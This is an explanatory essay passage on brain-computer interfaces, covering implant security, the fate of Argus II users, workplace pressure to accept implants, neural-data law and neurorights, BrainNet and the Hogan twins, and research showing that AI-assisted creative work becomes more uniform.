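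No criminal attack on a brain implant is publicly known, but other medical implants have had serious security flaws. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because someone nearby with the right equipment could have drained the battery or changed the heart's pacing. Brain data can also reveal private information without anyone hacking the device. In 2012 computer scientists showed volunteers wearing consumer headsets pictures of things like bank cards and numbers. The brain responds differently to familiar things, which helped the researchers guess private information, including digits of PINs, though far from perfectly.

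Engineers can encrypt the connection, limit the current with hardware that software can't override, and give the user an off switch. But some protections conflict with medical care, since a doctor treating an unconscious patient may need to get into the device without a password. Manufacturers also need a way to update the software, and one stolen key could open every implant of the same model. Kade's back door in *Nexus* was dangerous for the same reason.

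Rafferty suggests that hackers or an electromagnetic pulse might free people from a dictatorship by shutting down their implants. But criminals could also exploit any weakness the hackers used, and a pulse might also disable pacemakers and hospital equipment. People would be safer if they could each turn off their own implant.

### What happened to Second Sight's users

An implant can make someone dependent just by being useful and hard to replace. The Californian company Second Sight sold the Argus II, which gave some vision to people blinded by a disease of the retina. A camera in the user's glasses sent pictures to a small processor worn on the body, which transmitted signals to 60 electrodes in the eye. Users saw flashes and patches of light, enough for some to find a doorway or follow the lines of a crossing.

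More than 350 people received Second Sight's retinal implants. The company stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly went bankrupt. Reporters for *IEEE Spectrum* found in 2022 that many users had heard little or nothing from the company about what this meant for them. When Jeroen Perk's processor broke in late 2020, he could see again only because people in the small community of users and doctors found him spare parts. Ross Doerr's doctors wanted an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour, but they couldn't get technical advice from Second Sight about scanning someone with the implant, so he had a different scan. Barbara Campbell's implant had failed years earlier in a New York subway station. She left it in her eye because removing it would have meant more surgery.

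The company's users had almost no control over what happened to them, even though it didn't set out to coerce anyone. Rita Leggett had as little control when her seizure-warning implant had to come out. A supplier that wanted to exploit its users could raise the price of repairs or demand more of their data, and the users would find it hard to refuse.

This risk would be greater with Musk's tertiary layer. The Argus II kept working until a part failed, whereas an AI in the cloud could stop the day its user missed a payment. To prevent this kind of coercion, regulators could require companies to set aside money for long-term support before selling an implant, to store spare parts, and to publish the designs if they close. Removal should also be free, though nobody can promise it will be safe.

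### From "you may merge" to "you cannot work unless you do"

Workers would feel competitive pressure to have brain surgery only if an implant made healthy people clearly better at paid work. No implant has been shown to do this, so this pressure is still hypothetical. The Chinese helmets show that employers will require workers to wear brain sensors, but workers can take a helmet off at the end of a shift.

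Suppose an implant let office workers do a fifth more work. The first person to get one might win a promotion. Once half the staff had implants, the manager could set targets that only those workers could meet, without mentioning surgery. When everyone had one, the firm would get more work done, but no worker would have an advantage over the others, and all of them would carry the medical risk. The last person to agree would have much less choice than the first, even if nobody threatened either of them. The father in *Feed* gave in to this kind of pressure, and Dean Ball doubted that governments could protect people who resisted it.

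Much of the pressure to get a brain interface comes from the argument that people need one to keep up with AI. If Musk is right that people without augmentation will be left behind, they would find it hard to refuse. He can reply that he is only making a prediction, and that a doctor who tells a patient they will die without an operation is not coercing them.

Musk and Altman may be like a doctor who helped to cause the illness he treats, because they are developing AI as well as brain interfaces. They argue that somebody would build superhuman AI anyway. If that is true, they are offering a way out of a danger they could not prevent. But if people could halt or slow AI, they are helping to create the pressure that would make their interfaces hard to refuse.

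A brain implant powerful enough to help people keep up with AI would also put heavy pressure on everyone else to get one, because anyone who refused would be at a disadvantage. People might then accept a permanent implant for an advantage that could last only a few years.

A law against employers requiring implants would help, but it would not be enough, because an employer could obey it and still reward the fastest workers. To make refusal a real option, governments would also have to limit the targets employers set, reserve some work for people without implants, or make sure people could live decently without a job. The last of these would be useful even if nobody merged, because AI could take the jobs of people with or without implants.

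### The law in late 2026

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires legislators to protect brain activity and the information it produces. It is broad enough to apply to governments and employers, and to cover brain stimulation, but it leaves the detailed rules to ordinary legislation.

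Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, soon tested it. He bought a headset from the American company Emotiv, which stored his brain data on its servers and would not let him export the data without a paid licence. He sued, and Emotiv said that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymised the data. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the Chilean authorities to assess the device. The judges held that using the data for research required specific consent. The ruling concerned one customer's control of his recordings from a simple headset and did not settle what an employer may ask of its staff.

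The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data under its general powers. The proposed MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would have the commission study neural data and recommend rules, and would lead to guidance on federal agencies' use of neurotechnology. The act would not by itself stop an employer from collecting brain data or give people a right to refuse.

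At least five states, including California and Colorado, protect neural data to some extent. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* explains that Colorado's law covers neural data only if someone uses them, or intends to use them, to identify a person. The law might not apply to a company that already knows its customer's name and only wants to measure their mood. Mondaq's *Neural Data Is The Next Frontier In Biometric Privacy* says that most of the state measures protect consumers, although California's privacy law also covers workers' data. An Illinois bill would require employers and others to give written notice and get consent before collecting neural data, and would let people sue, but it had not become law when Mondaq described it.

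A California bill, AB 1883, would go further by stopping employers from collecting brain data except for safety. By August 2026 it had passed the Assembly and most stages in the Senate, CalMatters reported. The exception could still allow fatigue helmets, which employers usually justify on safety grounds.

UNESCO's 2025 recommendation is the broadest of these measures. It covers devices that change brain activity as well as those that record it. In it, UNESCO asks governments to protect workers and opposes pressure to accept augmentation, which comes closer than any of the other measures to addressing the problem of competition. But the recommendation is not binding, so a worker cannot use it to sue an employer, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty.

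| Measure | Employers | Governments | Stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Yes, in principle | Yes | Yes, in principle |
| US state privacy laws | Mostly no | Generally no | No |
| MIND Act (proposed) | Study only | Guidance for federal agencies | Study only |
| UNESCO recommendation | Yes, but not binding | Yes, but not binding | Yes, but not binding |

### Whether people need new "neurorights"

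The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and others have campaigned for "neurorights", new human rights that would protect things including mental privacy, personal identity and free will. They argue that older rights were written before anyone could record or alter the brain in this way, and that a clear new right could guide courts before the technology spreads.

Critics such as the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz reply that human rights law already protects privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought. Freedom of thought is especially strong, because a government may not restrict what people think even in an emergency. Adding new rights could imply that the old ones don't cover brain interfaces, and having more rights may weaken each one. Critics also object to treating brain data as unique when a search history may reveal more about someone than a headset can.

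Ienca's distinction between reading thoughts and inferring traits supports the critics on this last point. An employer can infer depression from brainwaves, typing speed or sleep data, and each is equally unfair. A rule limiting what employers may infer would protect more people than one that covered only neural data. Decoding inner speech is different, because until now a person could always keep a thought private by saying nothing.

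Existing rights seem broad enough to forbid the worst uses of brain interfaces, but they are too general to specify how long a manufacturer must support an implant or which data an employer must delete. Device regulation and labour law are needed to fill those gaps. The Emotiv case doesn't settle the dispute, because the Chilean judges relied on older privacy protections as well as the new amendment. Neither old rights nor new ones would help much in the dictatorship Rafferty fears, because no independent court would be left to enforce them.

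## Whether linking minds and machines makes people alike

People who link their minds to one another or to the same AI might become more alike, even if nobody coerces them. In much of the fiction about cyborgs and group minds, they do. But almost all the experts Urban asked in 2017 expected people to act as one when it suited them and to remain individuals otherwise. According to Wait But Why, they reasoned that technology has made it much easier to express oneself and customise one's life than it was 50, 100 or 500 years ago.

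Both predictions treat two kinds of loss as one. The first is a loss of will, when people can no longer refuse, disagree or want something others don't, and the second is a loss of variety, when they start to think, write and choose more alike. Either can happen without the other. The Focused slaves in *A Deepness in the Sky* have little will left but do very different work. A million people could also freely choose the same holiday because the same assistant suggested it.

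Separating the two losses makes the predictions testable. If linked people stopped refusing one another's requests, or produced work more alike than similar people without the link, that would support the fiction. The experts would be supported if linked people kept quarrelling and their work became more varied. The historical trend is weaker evidence than either result, because printing and the internet gave people more to choose from, while a device that joins brains or supplies ideas might affect how they choose.

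### What a story can show

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, warned in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) against treating films as if they were historical cases. He used the Borg as an example. He argued that viewers know the Borg aren't real, but after seeing a few of them, they still put anyone with a brain-computer interface in the same category and expect that person to be cold and uncompassionate. They wonder whether the future will contain Borg, and forget to ask how anyone knows that linking brains makes people less nice.

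Stories make poor forecasts partly because a writer has to pick one course of events and fill it with detail, while a forecaster can give several outcomes different probabilities or admit to having no idea. Writers also need an entertaining plot. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly going extinct, although this may be much likelier than a heroic victory over robots, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. A story about people who linked their brains and carried on with their jobs would be dull too.

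Yudkowsky once made this mistake over Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Someone had suggested that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer interfaces to raise intelligence much, since the novel's most advanced traveller isn't especially powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the traveller had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending a fictional character's abilities.

Wei Dai (2010), in *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight*, answered that fiction can provide insight even if it can't provide much evidence. For example, it can show readers a possibility they should have taken seriously but had never considered, since people, unlike perfect reasoners, often overlook such possibilities. A commenter objected that in a sane world people would get these ideas from serious analysis of the future, not from whatever suits an entertaining story. That may be true, but in 1966,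 when there was little such analysis to read, the Cybermen were already making viewers worry about replacement surgery.

Fiction can also help people find out what they value. *Learning from counterfactuals* (2020) argues that reactions to imagined events can reasonably inform real decisions, because the same brain experiences both. A reader who is sorry when Breq loses her other bodies in *Ancillary Justice* has learned that a group mind need not seem horrible. But the novel doesn't show how likely a good group mind is, and six works about forced conversion don't show how likely that is either. The same is true of hopeful fiction, so Banks's Culture is not evidence that the experts are right.

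### Three brains and a falling block

Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018), in *BrainNet*, linked the brains of three people at a time so that they could play a simple version of *Tetris*. Fifteen healthy volunteers took part, in five groups. In each group, two "Senders" could see a block and the gap it had to fill. The third person, the "Receiver", could see only the block and had to decide whether to turn it upside down. They sat in different rooms and could communicate only through the equipment, which worked like this:

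1. Each Sender looked at one of two flashing lights. One flashed 17 times a second and meant "rotate", and the other flashed 15 times a second and meant "do not rotate". The visual part of the brain responds at the same rate as the light, so electrodes on the scalp could detect which one the Sender had chosen.
2. A computer sent the answers to a magnetic coil at the back of the Receiver's head. A strong pulse made the Receiver see a phosphene, which meant "rotate". A weaker pulse produced no flash, which meant "do not rotate".
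3. The two Senders' answers arrived eight seconds apart, and the Receiver's screen showed whose answer was arriving.
4. The Receiver made a decision and communicated it by looking at one of two flashing lights, as the Senders had.
5. The Senders saw the result and could send a correction before the block landed.

On average, the groups got 13 of 16 blocks right, or 81 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers made one Sender in each group unreliable by forcing that person's messages to be wrong in 10 of the 16 trials. Over the session, the Receivers increasingly followed the reliable Sender.

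Very little information passed between the brains. Judging by how closely the Receivers' decisions matched the Senders', the reliable Senders conveyed about 0.34 bits per answer and the unreliable ones about 0.05, out of a maximum of one bit. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the small sample could have inflated each figure by about 0.045, so the unreliable Senders may have conveyed almost nothing. Senders had ten seconds to choose, and the pulses came eight seconds apart, so even a perfect link would have carried only two bits in 18 seconds, much less than speech can.

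The Receivers could still decide for themselves. They saw a flash, knew who had sent it, and could ignore it. But a flash with an agreed meaning is more like an ordinary signal than a shared thought, so the experiment can't show what a closer link would do to people.

Two other experiments come closer to the loss of individuality depicted in the fiction. In 2013 members of the same laboratory detected one person's intention to move and used it to stimulate another person's motor cortex, which made that person's hand move. In a separate project, researchers connected the brains of several rats through implanted electrodes and used the connected brains to solve problems, including a weather-forecasting task. The rats didn't know about the task or that they were collaborating, so a group can evidently compute something together without any of its members agreeing to it.

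*Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes larger networks of human brains as still theoretical and presents faster wireless networks as the way to make them practical. But BrainNet was slow because of the equipment that read and wrote brain activity, so a faster network would not have helped.

### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan have a much richer connection between their brains than any laboratory has made. The Canadian twins, born in 2006, are joined at the head and share a single skull containing four cerebral hemispheres, according to The Walrus' *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self*. A thin band of tissue appears to connect Krista's thalamus to Tatiana's. The thalamus relays most sensory information to the rest of the brain.

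When the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana were two, their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes, put electrodes on her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. The visual area at the back of Krista's brain responded strongly, and the test also worked with the twins' roles reversed. The neurosurgeon did not publish the results. *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011) describes a less formal test by their neurologist, who handed Tatiana a stuffed turkey where Krista couldn't see it and asked Krista what it was. "Robin?" she said. David Carmel, a neuroscientist at New York University, suggested that Krista might be picking up clues from her sister's tiny movements. Such clues could explain a close guess about a toy, but they less easily explain the response to the strobe.

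The twins also seem to share touch, taste and some control of their bodies. *A case of shared consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) draws on later documentaries, in which each twin can reportedly move one of her sister's limbs as well as her own. The twins have said they talk to each other in their heads. The philosopher Tom Cochrane proposes a simple test of this, in which they would silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and then say it at the same moment. Nobody seems to have tried it, and when he wrote, no one had published a thorough scientific report on the twins.

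Krista and Tatiana have nevertheless remained two people with different tastes. One likes ketchup, and the other tries to stop her sister from eating it or to scrape it off her own tongue. Dominus reports that Krista likes it, and Cochrane that Tatiana does, which shows how much of the evidence consists of family stories. Dominus saw a clearer case at a hotel dinner, when Krista bit into a chicken finger, Tatiana cried that it was "too yucky", and Krista tried to push it into her sister's mouth. Their mother described Tatiana as more light-hearted and Krista as more of a bully. In five days with the family, Dominus often heard each girl say "I" but never "we".

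Krista and Tatiana's feelings may be less separate than their tastes. Their mother has said that when one gets angry the other does too, and that she has never seen only one of them happy. But after Tatiana hurt herself in a sledging accident, Krista said she had felt it but it hadn't hurt her.

Cochrane thinks the twins probably share some experiences while remaining two subjects. He compares this to two people who hear the same note, D, one with an F sharp and the other with an F natural. The first hears a major third and the second a minor third, so the whole sounds different to each although they share a part. In the same way, the twins could share a taste that one enjoys and the other can't stand.

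The Hogan twins are good evidence that two people can share sensations without losing their wills or preferences. They are much weaker evidence about adults who might link their brains later, because the twins' brains developed with the connection from before birth, and it seems to carry mostly sensations and moods, not opinions. They are also thought to be identical and have spent every moment together, so nobody can tell whether the connection has made them more alike than they would have been anyway.

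A lifetime of closeness doesn't necessarily make people want the same life. Ladan and Laleh Bijani were Iranian sisters who were also joined at the head. They wanted so much to live apart that at 29 they had surgery to separate them, despite a 50 percent chance of survival, and both died.

### Writers who use the same AI

Few people have linked brains, but many now consult the same few AI models, so researchers can already measure whether this makes their work more alike. The usual starting point is a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but those stories were also more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes the same pattern in brainstorming with ChatGPT.

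*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined the studies available at the time and found that working with AI reduced the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, which is usually considered a large effect. The estimate is quite uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33) because only six of the 127 results, covering 1,017 participants, measured diversity.

Part of the explanation is that the models' own ideas are less varied than people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared the two in five datasets and found this in all of them. The differences ranged from fairly small (0.38 standard deviations) to very large (5.5). People who start from a narrower set of ideas are likely to end up with more similar ones.

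If so, it should matter whether an AI supplies the idea or only helps to express it. Dong and Yakura (2026) tested this in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* by asking people to write metaphors in English. One group had no AI, a second received both a metaphor and an explanation of it from an AI, and a third thought of their own metaphors and used AI only for the explanation. Software then turned each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how close it was to the average of the others on the same topic. A higher score means the metaphors were more alike.

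| Source of the metaphor | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| The writer, without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| The writer, with AI help on the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI suggestions | 0.457 | 0.451 |

AI suggestions made the metaphors more alike, while AI help with the explanation had no detectable effect on them. Without AI, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors as a group than native speakers. This difference was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas, but the experiment was not precise enough to establish that the gap had narrowed. Among those using AI, non-native speakers who worked with it in their own language produced the most varied metaphors, though Dong and Yakura treat this result as exploratory.

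When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, the writing of people who had kept their own ideas and used AI only for the explanation also became more alike. Similarly, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI left the core content much the same but made the style simpler and more uniform.

Better design might preserve more variety. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having an AI generate 300 story plots while playing ten different characters. Writers given these more varied plots produced stories that were less alike, so at least part of the problem seems to come from everyone using a model in the same way. But when Dong and Yakura asked three AI models to imitate each of their human writers, using details such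 as age, education and first language, even the best model produced only about three-quarters of the variety of the people who wrote without AI.

These experiments mostly cover short creative tasks, and *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested only a few combinations of models, tasks and users. The experiments don't show that years of using AI make people's personalities or beliefs more alike. But they are evidence against the experts' confident prediction that technology will keep making people more individual, at least where it supplies the ideas.

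People in the experiments still made their own choices. In Dong and Yakura's study, those who took the AI's ideas had a good reason to, because their metaphors got higher ratings. This helps a writer who wants one good story, but it may make it harder for a publisher to find something new among a thousand submissions.

Sameness would also weaken Musk's argument that billions of people with AI extensions would keep one another in check. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 60 per cent chance of judging a proposal correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will almost certainly be right. If they all follow the same AI, which is also right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong 40 per cent of the time, even though everyone is still free to disagree.

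### When a suggestion feels like one's own idea

A writer who uses a chatbot can think of an idea first and then ask for help. Two studies cited by Dong and Yakura suggest that this order preserves more original ideas. A tertiary layer could remove that choice, because it might offer an idea before the user had finished forming their own.

Naam thought that facts from the cloud might eventually come to mind like memories. This would do little harm to variety among people, since everyone ought to agree on facts such as the boiling point of water. But if opinions, tastes and plans arrived the same way, people could become more alike without noticing that these came from a common source.

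They would also find it harder to resist. BrainNet's Receivers could learn which Sender to trust because a screen showed whose answer was arriving and they later saw whether it had been right. The woman whose electrode made her despair had no sign that the feeling came from the device, and took it to be her own. Someone who can't tell an AI's suggestion from their own wish can't decide to refuse it, so people who became more alike could also lose the ability to choose for themselves, even if nobody intended either.

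The experts could still be right if each person's AI adapted closely enough to that person. An AI that learned from someone's own memories and associations might help them develop ideas that nobody else would have had, much as working in their own language may have helped the writers in Dong and Yakura's study. But this depends on how the AI works, and connecting it to the brain would not be enough. If billions of personal AIs were versions of the same model, they could speak in different styles and still recommend much the same things.

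No implant can deliver an idea yet, but researchers could test part of this on a screen. They could give two groups of writers the same AI suggestions, labeling them for one group and mixing them unmarked into the other writers' own notes. If the second group accepted more suggestions and produced more similar work, designers would have a strong reason to make an implant mark whatever came from the AI, perhaps with a faint sound or sensation. The owner could then treat the AI's suggestions like another person's advice. But the mark would also remind the owner that the AI was separate, and Musk wants the tertiary layer to remove that feeling.
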